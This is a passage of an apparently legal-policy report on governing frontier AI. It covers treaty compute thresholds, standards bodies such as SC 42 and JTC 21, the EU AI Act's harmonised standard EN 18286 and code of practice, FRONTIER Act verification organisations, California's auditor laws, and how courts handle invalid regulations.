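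Putting the 10^27 threshold in an annex makes it easier to change. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. The change binds every party after six months, even those that voted against it. An AI treaty could use the same method to lower the threshold to 10^26, since the states that ratified it would have agreed to the procedure in advance.

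The change might still not reach the Californian company. In NRDC v. EPA (2006), an environmental group argued that the US government had allowed more use of a pesticide, methyl bromide, than the parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed at their meetings. The appeals court in Washington held that American courts could not enforce these post-treaty decisions as law. It thought a different answer would raise serious doubts about whether Congress may hand lawmaking to an international body. The United States could avoid the problem by authorising its own regulator to adopt each new figure after notice and comment.

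The treaty would also need a precise definition of a training run. LawAI describes how the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit, so they did not break the treaty. A more precise ban followed in 1979. A developer could exploit a similar gap by training a model to 9 × 10^26 operations, stopping, and calling the next 9 × 10^26 a separate run. The annex should therefore count all the computation used to build a model, including any earlier version it was built from.

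A US-China agreement could be quicker to reach because only two governments would have to agree, and either could suspend its own duties if the other committed a serious breach. But developers in France or the United Arab Emirates would have no duties under it. The two governments could regulate their own companies' foreign data centres by writing national laws that apply to those companies wherever they operate, but they could not require France to report anything without its consent.

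Whichever method governments chose, the Californian company might already have a similar duty in Europe. The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25 operations, or risk a fine. The Act generally doesn't cover models for internal research, so the international rule would mainly add notice of those models and of models never offered in Europe.

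### An agency that certifies countries

Several researchers have proposed a permanent international agency for AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) contains one of the more detailed designs. Its International AI Organization would set standards for how governments oversee AI and certify the countries that meet them, but would not certify companies or models. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contained AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

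The proposal fits the way international power normally works, because the organisation would deal with states and each state would license and punish its own developers. Aviation offers a precedent, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether other governments supervise their airlines in line with ICAO's standards. In May 2021 it lowered Mexico's rating, and Mexican airlines could not add new routes to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. The FAA imposed this restriction under American law, not on ICAO's orders.

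States would have to make most of the difficult choices in the founding treaty, including who grants certificates. If governments voted on certificates, they could protect their allies, but independent inspectors would need access to laboratories that many governments regard as strategic assets. The treaty would also need a procedure for withdrawing a certificate, since a country that lost one could lose much of its technology trade. An opt-out rule like ICAO's would be a quick way to set standards, but a country could reject a standard and still demand its certificate. It would be better to let any country reject a standard but withdraw its certificate if it does.

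The organisation's remit would cover only civilian AI, so a government could move its riskiest project into the defence ministry and keep its certificate. The organisation could not claim an implied power over military AI, because the treaty would have deliberately excluded it, and the 1996 opinion suggests that a court would enforce such a limit.

Import bans would also have to satisfy trade law. Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed not to ban one another's goods except for reasons such as protecting human life or essential security interests. A ban on goods from a country with no proper oversight of dangerous models might qualify, but a ban would be harder to justify if the country had strict laws of its own but had refused to join.

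The ban could still put pressure on countries that never consented to the organisation, without giving it legal power over them. That pressure depends on trade, and it would be weakest against the countries that matter most. A small exporting country might join to keep its customers. But a country that banned every product made with American AI would have to give up much of its office software, so the United States could probably stay outside and keep selling.

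## Private standards bodies and licensed auditors

Private organisations write many of the technical rules that AI companies follow. Like any private agreement, these rules bind only people who have accepted them, unless a public authority gives them legal effect, as when a legislature refers to them in a statute.

### Who writes AI standards

A technical standard describes an agreed way to make, test or manage something. The best-known AI standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two private associations in Geneva. Their members are national standards bodies, which may be government agencies, as in China, or private non-profits, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI).

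ISO and IEC set up a joint committee on AI, known as SC 42, in 2017, and ANSI runs its secretariat. Each participating country has one vote, so Ireland's counts as much as the United States', and companies have none. A draft becomes a standard if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all the votes are against it. Companies still have a lot of influence, because each national body takes its position from a committee of volunteers, many of whom work for technology companies. Their employers pay for their time and travel. Membership fees and sales of standards fund ISO and IEC.

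In Europe, two private organisations in Brussels, CEN and CENELEC, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in 2021 to write AI standards. Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, runs the secretariat. The voters are national standards bodies, including some from outside the EU, such as Britain's and Turkey's. Larger countries have more weight in formal votes. Organisations such as ETUC, which represents trade unions, and ANEC, which represents consumers, can comment on drafts but cannot vote. The EU partly funds their standards work.

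ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reports that around 200 people registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that more than half of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, later took up a complaint about the committee. The complainant had asked the Commission about the committee's transparency rules and mix of experts, according to an Ombudsman case document. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make sure the standards bodies work more openly (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request does not bind the Commission or the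 standards bodies.

### Contracts and public purchasing

A contract is the simplest way to give a standard legal force. Suppose a bank buys AI systems only from suppliers certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI work. If a supplier promises in the contract to stay certified and then loses its certificate, the bank can sue. The supplier's duty comes from the contract and from the law that makes contracts enforceable.

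Governments can also make private standards binding through their purchasing. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 directs US federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical instead of writing their own. An agency can therefore make a private standard a condition of a contract without issuing a regulation. Public buyers in the EU may also refer to standards, but they must accept a bid that meets the same need in an equivalent way. A government that buys a lot of AI can influence the whole industry through its contracts, though a developer with no government customers can refuse to follow the standard.

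### Writing a standard into law

A legislature or an agency can also order companies to follow a named standard without reprinting it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. For example, under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary might propose a regulation requiring every safety framework to follow the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001. The Act and the regulation would create the duty, and ISO would supply only the wording.

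When a US agency incorporates a standard by reference, federal rules limit the incorporation to the edition that the agency names. If ISO published a new edition in 2029, American developers would have to keep following the old one until the Under Secretary adopted the new one through notice and comment. This is inconvenient in a fast-moving field, but it prevents ISO from changing American law without the approval of an American official.

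The Office of the Federal Register must also approve the reference, and people affected by the regulation must have reasonable access to the standard. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with access in a 2022 case about a directive that relied on ISO methods for measuring tar and nicotine in cigarettes. The EU had not published the methods in its Official Journal. The Court held that they could not bind the public in general but did bind cigarette makers, who could get them from their national standards bodies.

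The U.S. House of Representatives bill itself is less demanding. It would require a large developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches", but it would not prescribe particular standards.

### From the Commission's request to a European standard

The EU gives some voluntary standards legal effect. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard, checks the result against its request and may then cite it in the Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a product that follows a "harmonised" standard cited in this way is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, though a regulator can rebut the presumption. A company may instead prove compliance another way, but that usually costs more and leaves it less certain of the result.

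The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act had passed, with a deadline of April 2025. It later revised the request to match the final Act. The request covered quality management, among other subjects, meaning the internal procedures a company uses to make sure its systems comply. According to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001, which seemed an obvious model, did not fully match the Act. JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286.

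The committee missed the deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure for several late standards, calling it exceptional and temporary. Under their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that passes the public enquiry, in which national bodies vote and comment, would not need a second vote, and any comments would wait for the next edition. The law firm CMS reports that some of the organisations' drafters expected the shortcut to seriously harm standard-setting.

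CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286 in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of the standard, the first to support the AI Act. It was still only a private document. The Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records. The citation allowed the standard to support a presumption of compliance without changing its text.

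The presumption may cover less than companies hope. Smith expected EN 18286 to create a presumption of compliance with Article 17, on quality management, but the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes* describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for high-risk systems themselves. A company that relies on EN 18286 alone still has to meet those requirements, such as the ones on data quality and human oversight.

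No company needs the presumption yet, because the European Union amended the AI Act in July to postpone the main duties for high-risk uses. They now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The recitals of the amendment, *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), attribute part of an unexpectedly heavy burden on companies to late standards. JTC 21 has no power to delay a law, but its lateness gave the legislature a reason to do so.

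If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or write an inadequate standard, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications" by implementing act, after consulting outside experts. These create the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, and a company that does not follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission may not use this power while a suitable harmonised standard is in the Official Journal or likely to appear there soon. It could therefore no longer easily replace EN 18286, but it could still adopt specifications on subjects for which JTC 21 has not finished its work.

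### Two judgments on harmonised standards

James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt (2016) concerned crushed stone that a builder had used under a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the floors and ceilings. The builder spent about €1.5 million on repairs and sued the supplier, partly because the stone did not meet a European standard. The Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it could interpret a standard that a private body had written.

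The Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, because such a standard is part of EU law. It reasoned that the Commission had requested and supervised the standard, and that the standard implemented a directive and had legal effects. The Court did not say that standards are compulsory. The presumption that products meeting the standard are fit for use helped a supplier to put its stone on the market, but it did not settle whether the stone was good enough under an Irish contract of sale.

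Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and Right to Know, an Irish group, relied on this judgment when they asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It reasoned that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them, and that this public interest outweighed the standards bodies' commercial interest.

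Under the two judgments, a national court that is unsure what EN 18286 means can now ask the Court of Justice. It is less clear whether that Court could declare a harmonised standard invalid, so someone who thinks EN 18286 does not meet the AI Act's requirements would do better to challenge the Commission's decision to cite it, which is plainly an act of an EU institution.

Anyone can also ask the Commission for access to the standard instead of buying it. The German standards body, DIN (2026), sells even the draft from €149.80. The Court did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards, so a reader who posts a copy online may still face a lawsuit. ISO and IEC have sued the Commission for releasing standards based on theirs. If they lose, standards bodies will have to find other income, probably from higher membership fees or more public money.

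In 2023 the US federal appeals court in Washington reached a similar result on different grounds. It held that Public.Resource.Org could post standards that federal regulations incorporate, because non-commercial copying of this kind is fair use under copyright law.

### International standards in trade law

Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base compulsory technical rules for products on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Governments accepted this duty by ratifying the agreement, and it applies to them rather than to companies, so a company that ignores an ISO standard does not break trade law.

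The EU lost a case on this article in 2002. Its rules reserved the name "sardines" for one species of fish, found mainly in European waters. An international food standard also allowed names such as "Peruvian sardines" for related species, and Peru complained. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU had not based its rules on the standard and that Peru had shown the standard to be suitable.

Another country might complain under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade that the EU passed over ISO/IEC 42001 in favour of its own standard. The complaint would have some basis, because the two standards cover similar ground. But the EU could answer that ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue its own goals responsibly, whereas the AI Act protects the health, safety and rights of other people. The agreement also covers only goods, so it would apply to AI inside a medical scanner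 but probably not to a model that customers use over the internet, which looks more like a service. Even a country that won might gain little, because the WTO's Appellate Body has had no members since 2020 and a losing government can block a ruling by appealing.

### Standards in the courtroom

In most countries, someone who suffers harm can sue a company for failing to take reasonable care. Judges and juries often use industry standards as evidence of what care was reasonable. If thieves stole a model's weights and used them for fraud, a victim might point out that the developer had ignored a well-known computer security standard. The standard does not bind the court, because the duty of care comes from the general law of negligence and the court decides what that duty requires in each case.

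A company can follow the custom of its industry and still be held liable. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two coal barges sank in a storm off the American east coast after the tugs towing them, which had no working radios, missed the weather warnings. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The ruling matters for frontier AI, where a handful of companies could set a low standard by all doing the same thing.

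### The code of practice for general-purpose models

EN 18286 covers high-risk AI systems, not frontier models as such. For general-purpose models, the AI Act currently relies on a code of practice. The AI Office organised the drafting and appointed 13 independent experts to lead it. More than 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and civil society took part. The experts published the final text in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In August the Commission and the member states' AI Board endorsed it as an adequate way to comply.

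OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are among the companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing creates no new legal duty. The AI Act already requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risk, and signatories can use the code to show how they do so. Providers that do not sign must show the European Commission another adequate method. The Commission also considers commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

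The code is more detailed than the Act. For example, signatories agree to decide who in the company oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets these measures using the methods lawyers apply to statutes, and gives companies a checklist. A signatory that never assigns the four roles has not broken the AI Act for that reason alone. But it can no longer rely on that part of the code as proof of compliance, and the Commission may ask what it does instead.

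As adopted in 2024, Article 56 of the Act let the Commission give a code "general validity within the Union" by implementing act. The August 2025 endorsement was only an assessment and did not use this power.

It is unclear how general validity would affect a company like Meta. On a broad reading, the company would have to follow the code without having signed it. On a narrow reading, the code would become an officially approved method of compliance throughout the EU, but companies could still choose another. The narrow reading seems better, because the Act expressly allows other methods and an implementing act cannot remove a choice that the legislature gave. Even so, a company that refused to follow the code would find it harder to persuade the Commission that its own method was good enough.

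### What a verification organisation would decide

The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would apply the bill's test of whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, this test is the benchmark for every IVO assessment.

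Under the bill, a large developer's yearly auditor checks only whether the company has followed its own framework. An IVO must also decide whether the framework is good enough.

Suppose a model is likely to bring benefits worth $5 billion a year, and a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. If one independent verification organisation (IVO) puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.5 per cent a year, the expected annual loss is $2.5 billion and the model passes. If another IVO puts the chance at 2 per cent, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model fails. The result changes at 1 per cent, and no existing method can reliably distinguish a risk of 0.5 per cent from one of 2 per cent. The IVOs may also disagree about what counts as a benefit, or whether profits for a few companies can make up for deaths among the public.

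These are choices of policy, so an IVO does more than check compliance. But its conclusions are not binding rules, because the July text does not require anyone to obey them. At least every six months, the IVO issues a report recommending corrective actions. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do in response. The IVO then has seven days to say whether that is adequate, and the developer must send the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary. A developer could reply that it intends to do nothing, but it must reply, and it must disclose the IVO's report apart from permitted redactions. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce, who decides separately whether to suspend the model.

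The bill tells the Under Secretary to make regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". This may only mean that an IVO must sometimes demand corrections or lose its licence, in which case its role remains advisory. But if the Under Secretary used the provision to make developers carry out whatever an IVO recommends, a private body would decide what a company must do.

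### Limits on giving public power to private bodies

US courts are suspicious of laws that let private bodies make binding rules. In Carter v. Carter Coal Co. (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let the largest coal producers and the miners' representatives jointly set maximum working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected that the statute let some private companies regulate their competitors. Four years later it upheld a new coal law because a public commission set the prices and the industry's boards only assisted.

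The next major case concerned Amtrak, the passenger railway. A 2008 statute required Amtrak and a federal agency to write punctuality standards together for passenger trains, which often run on tracks belonging to freight railways. The freight companies argued that Amtrak was a private competitor. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak counted as part of the government for this purpose, because the government owned most of its shares and chose most of its board. The appeals court then found that Amtrak's commercial interest made the scheme unfair. In 2018 it removed an arbitration clause that could have forced the agency to accept the standards Amtrak wanted, and left the rest of the scheme in place.

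An IVO could not rely on the Amtrak ruling, since the government would neither own it nor appoint its directors. It resembles the private authority that regulates American horse racing. A 2020 law let that authority write rules on doping and racetrack safety, subject to approval by the FTC. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New Orleans struck the law down because the FTC could not reject a rule merely for being bad policy. Congress then let the FTC change the rules itself, and two other appeals courts upheld the amended law. The New Orleans court accepted the rule-making part in 2024 but objected to the authority's power to investigate and punish people without enough supervision. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three decisions and told the courts to reconsider them in light of Consumers' Research. In that case, it had accepted a private company's calculations because the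 FCC made the final decision.

The IVO scheme as introduced would probably survive a private nondelegation challenge. IVOs must be independent of the AI industry, which addresses the main objection in Carter Coal. The Under Secretary must approve every element of an IVO's plan, including its benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time and revoke the IVO's licence, and only the Secretary can stop a model.

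Compulsory corrective action would be harder to defend. The bill gives a developer no way to ask the Under Secretary to overrule an IVO's recommendation, and revoking the IVO's licence later does not help a developer that must comply now. Congress could fix this by making a recommendation binding only after the Under Secretary has reviewed and adopted it. The review would delay corrective action, but the duty to comply would then come from a public official.

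### California's auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors. SB 813 also uses the term "independent verification organization", but gives these bodies much less to do. Its final text does not require any developer to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 places its duties on auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The table compares both laws with the federal bill.

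| | FRONTIER Act IVO (proposed) | SB 813 IVO | AB 1405 auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire one? | Yes, if it is very large | No | Not under AB 1405, but another state law may require an audit |
| Who admits the auditor? | The Under Secretary, by licence | California's Government Operations Agency, by designation | The same agency, by registration |
| What does the auditor judge? | Whether the model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk | The risks of an AI system or model | The internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law |
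| What is the effect? | A report to the Under Secretary, and a referral to the Secretary if catastrophe is imminent | None on its own, but a court may consider an audit that follows a standard identified under the law | A report to the company |
| When does it start? | Licensing rules within 180 days of enactment | The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria | Auditors must register from 1 January 2029 |

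Amendments in the legislature removed most of SB 813's force. In an earlier version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, a state commission would have published minimum and advanced safety standards. Under the final law, the agency identifies existing standards with help from working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Sen. McNerney's office calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

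The law does not make anyone liable merely for failing to meet one of these standards. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a good audit gives the developer useful evidence but not immunity. This is close to the position in The T.J. Hooper.

AB 1405 gives private standards more direct force. A registered auditor must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist. The auditor may not check its own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An auditor that breaks these rules can lose its registration and with it the right to sell such audits. The statute does not name an edition of any standard, so standards bodies could change what auditors must do without a new vote by the legislature. The statute's words "widely recognized"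 and "appropriate" leave a court some room to reject a bad standard.

The federal bill's preemption clause would probably leave most of these laws in place, because it bars new obligations on AI developers and the laws mainly regulate auditors.

### Competition between private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a larger role for private bodies. Governments would set the results they want, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to choose one of these regulators, pay for its services and obey it. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and could pay higher salaries than a government agency.

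One objection to letting companies choose their own auditor is that they would choose the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities and could switch agencies if they disliked the result. Many securities with the highest rating later failed.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

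Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would check results and withdraw the licence of a regulator that failed. Similarly, under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO must lose its licence if a model it verified does not achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Congress's auditors would also report each year on whether IVOs were truly independent.

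This works better for pollution than for catastrophes. An inspector can measure a chimney again next week, but a lenient IVO might approve dangerous models for ten years before anything went wrong. The bill also lets developers choose their IVO and protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. An injured person could win only by proving wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Very few companies are large enough to need an IVO, so losing a single client could ruin an IVO. The Gujarat study suggests a remedy that Congress could adopt without changing the rest of the scheme. The Under Secretary would assign IVOs to developers and pay the IVOs from a fee on the industry.

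### When a company's own framework binds it

Several AI companies published safety frameworks before any law required them to. These frameworks are company policies, which a company can usually change whenever it likes. As with the White House Accord, a company that misleads customers or investors about its policy may face claims under other laws.

A statute can make the policy legally binding. According to the legislature's digest of AB 1405, SB 53 requires a large developer in California to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The duty has applied since January 2026. If a developer promises in its framework that two outside laboratories will test a model's safeguards before release, it breaks California law by releasing the model after only one has tested them.

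Companies keep some control because they can change their own commitments. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer in the example could reduce the number of laboratories from two to one, release the model the next day and explain the change weeks later. The FRONTIER Act has a similar 30-day rule, but the Under Secretary's minimum requirements would limit how far a company could weaken its framework. If those requirements included two outside tests, the developer would have to keep both, whatever its framework said.

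A framework that promises only to "aim" for two outside tests is hard to break, and fines for breaking a framework give lawyers a reason to prefer such wording. A regulator can require specific commitments instead, but the more it specifies, the less the company decides what its framework says.

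## Who decides that a body has exceeded its powers, and what follows

Regulators and standards bodies seldom admit that they have exceeded their powers, so somebody else has to decide. On Ross's account the decision changes nothing, because a rule made beyond its maker's powers never existed. *Validity and Invalidation* (Contreras 2024), an Oxford thesis, describes this as lawyers' usual view, in which an official who uses a power incorrectly has failed to create a legal act. In practice, however, courts and officials treat most defective rules as valid until a court with jurisdiction decides otherwise.

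### Why people obey rules that may be void

A company usually cannot tell from reading a regulation whether it is void. In Smith v East Elloe (1956), the English judge Lord Radcliffe observed that an official order "bears no brand of invalidity upon its forehead". A landowner claimed that a council had taken her property in bad faith, but a statute allowed only six weeks for challenges and she sued several years later. The House of Lords held that she was too late to attack the order and could only seek damages from the council's clerk. If she was right about the bad faith, then on Ross's view the council kept land it never had the power to take.

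Kelsen tried to explain such results by arguing that the law tacitly authorises officials to make rules either by meeting the stated conditions or by ignoring them and risking annulment. Critics reply that the conditions would then not be conditions. A simpler explanation keeps Ross's conditions and adds another norm of competence, which gives a court the power to decide conclusively whether an official met them. Until the court decides, people need a basis for acting, and a presumption that the rule is valid provides one. Without that presumption, each developer could exempt itself from any rule it disputed.

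The EU's Court of Justice presumes that an act of an EU institution is lawful until the institution withdraws it or the Court annuls it or declares it invalid. The exception is an act with defects so grave and obvious that the Court treats it as non-existent. Nobody ever has to obey a non-existent act, and it can be challenged at any time. A lower court held that the Commission's unauthenticated decision against plastics manufacturers was non-existent, but in 1994 the Court of Justice disagreed and only annulled it.

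A developer can ignore a rule and argue that it is void when the government sues, but this is risky. The FRONTIER Act's penalties run up to $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that ignored one requirement for a year and lost the argument could owe $365 million. American courts usually let a company challenge a rule without breaking it first. In Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB (2010), the Supreme Court explained that a company does not normally have to "bet the farm" by risking penalties in this way.

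Sometimes a developer cannot argue in its defence that the body exceeded its powers. In Yakus v. United States (1944), the government prosecuted Boston meat dealers for selling beef above a wartime price limit. Congress had given sellers 60 days to protest against such limits and required all challenges to go to a special court. The dealers had not used that procedure, and the Supreme Court upheld their convictions without deciding whether the limit was valid.

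In McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson (2025), the Supreme Court held that a defendant in a civil enforcement case can normally dispute an agency's reading of a statute unless Congress has expressly ruled that out. The U.S. House text bars defendants from challenging the validity of a final emergency order when the government sues to enforce it, but doesn't do the same for regulations. A developer that receives an emergency order would therefore have to sue to challenge it, and obey it in the meantime. Anyone who wilfully defies the order could face up to ten years in prison. A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would set fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

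A doubtful rule can also survive for decades because companies prefer to settle. Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Reopens DOE's Rarely Challenged Efficiency Standards* (2026) reports that in nearly fifty years courts have almost never tested how the US Department of Energy interprets its appliance-efficiency statute. The Department can offer companies large discounts on penalties if they settle, and a settlement sets no precedent.

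### Challenging a rule in the United States

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 lets people harmed by a final agency action ask a federal court to review it. The Constitution also requires them to have standing, meaning an actual or imminent injury that the agency caused and the court can remedy. A developer that must rewrite its safety framework to comply has standing.

People who think the rules are too weak may not have standing to sue. In FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine (2024), doctors challenged the drug regulator's decision to relax its rules on an abortion pill. The Supreme Court held unanimously that they lacked standing because they neither prescribed nor used the pill. Members of the public who fear an AI catastrophe would face a similar objection, so lawsuits are more likely to test whether the Under Secretary did too much than too little.

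A plaintiff generally has six years to challenge a regulation in court, unless a statute sets a shorter period. In Corner Post v. Board of Governors (2024), a truck stop that opened in 2018 challenged a 2011 regulation on debit-card fees. The Supreme Court allowed the case because the six years began when the regulation first injured the truck stop. The FRONTIER Act sets no shorter period for challenges to its regulations, so a company founded in 2035 might be able to challenge a regulation from 2027.

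Section 706 of the APA requires a court to "hold unlawful and set aside" a rule it finds unlawful. Courts have long understood this as vacatur, which ends the rule for everyone. If vacatur would cause serious disruption, the appeals court in Washington sometimes leaves a flawed rule in force while the agency corrects it. If only part of a regulation is unlawful, a court can remove that part and keep the rest, provided the rest still works and the agency would have adopted it alone. Courts can also remove invalid parts of statutes. The FRONTIER Act has no clause on severing invalid parts, but the Supreme Court presumes that Congress would want to keep the remainder.

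An injunction, by contrast, orders the government to act or to stop acting. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), a case about an executive order restricting birthright citizenship, six Justices held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue an injunction that protects everyone in the country. A court may protect the plaintiffs completely, even if this incidentally helps other people, but may go no further.

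*Trump v. CASA* has curbed nationwide injunctions less than many people expected. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) counted 34 cases with such injunctions from the first five months of Trump's second term. A year after the decision, the injunctions in 14 of those cases were still in effect, and courts had issued new ones in 16 other cases. An appeals court let an injunction against the citizenship order stand because the states that had sued needed it for complete relief. The *CASA* plaintiffs turned their lawsuit into a class action and won an injunction for the whole class. The law professor Mila Sohoni (2026) adds that associations can still seek relief for their members.

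In CASA, the Supreme Court expressly left open whether courts may vacate agency action under the APA, and lower courts have continued to use their powers under that Act. In December 2025 a federal judge in Maine paused a drug-reimbursement programme for everyone, not just the plaintiffs, according to Mondaq's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief*.

That may change. WilmerHale's *Universal Vacatur Returns To The Supreme Court* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the government petitioned the Court in October 2026 to end or limit universal vacatur. The government accepts that the rules in the case, on surprise medical bills, were partly unlawful. But it reads "set aside" as an instruction to disregard an unlawful rule in the case at hand, which would leave the rule in force against people who did not sue. As a fallback, it argues that judges should have discretion over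 whether to vacate a rule.

When the government made a similar argument in 2022, Chief Justice Roberts called it "fairly radical", but National Law Review's *Universal Vacatur in Transition* notes that Justice Gorsuch was sympathetic. The law professor Ronald Levin, cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Asks Supreme Court To 'Return the Lower Courts to Their Proper Role'* (2026), raises the practical objection that some rules, such as those on vehicle safety, need to apply consistently. Safety rules for frontier models probably do too, since a developer that won an exemption for itself could release models faster than its competitors. The other side's responses are due on 14 December 2026, and the Court will probably decide early in 2027 whether to hear the case.

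### A fine under an annulled rule

Suppose Congress passes the July text of the FRONTIER Act unchanged, and the Secretary of Commerce appoints an Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. The Under Secretary issues a regulation that requires every safety framework to provide for two outside tests before a model's release. Developer A's framework provides for only one. Assume, as the sponsors' summary implies, that a framework below the regulation's minimum violates the Act. The Under Secretary cannot impose a fine, so the Attorney General sues. In March 2029, a court orders developer A to pay $30 million for 30 days of violation. In March 2030, an appeals court rules in developer B's lawsuit that the Under Secretary needed Senate confirmation, and vacates the regulation.

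If A challenged the appointment in time and its appeal is still open, it should get its money back. In Lucia v. SEC (2018), the Supreme Court gave an investment adviser a new hearing before a different official after he challenged the appointment of the one who heard his case. A new hearing would not save the fine against A, because an invalidly appointed official issued the regulation itself. The government would normally owe A no interest, since it pays interest only where a law provides for it.

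If A paid and did not appeal, it will probably not recover the money. In Federated Department Stores v. Moitie (1981), several groups of customers lost similar antitrust cases. Some appealed and won, but the Supreme Court did not let the others sue again. A could ask the trial court to reopen the judgment for exceptional reasons, but a later ruling in another company's case is rarely enough.

The government could have saved the regulation by acting earlier. In 2016 a career official at the Food and Drug Administration signed a rule on e-cigarettes, and vaping businesses argued that she had not been validly appointed to issue rules. In Moose Jooce v. FDA (2020), the appeals court in Washington upheld the rule because the agency's commissioner had later ratified it. The FRONTIER Act gives only the Under Secretary the power to make rules, so ratification would be harder. Congress might have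 to create a Senate-confirmed post, or a court might have to give the Secretary power over the Under Secretary's rules, much as the Supreme Court did for patents in Arthrex.

Once the court has vacated the regulation, a validly appointed official cannot ratify it and would have to issue it again, normally after another round of public comments. The new version could not reinstate A's fine, because Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital (1988) bars agencies from making retroactive rules unless Congress has expressly allowed it.

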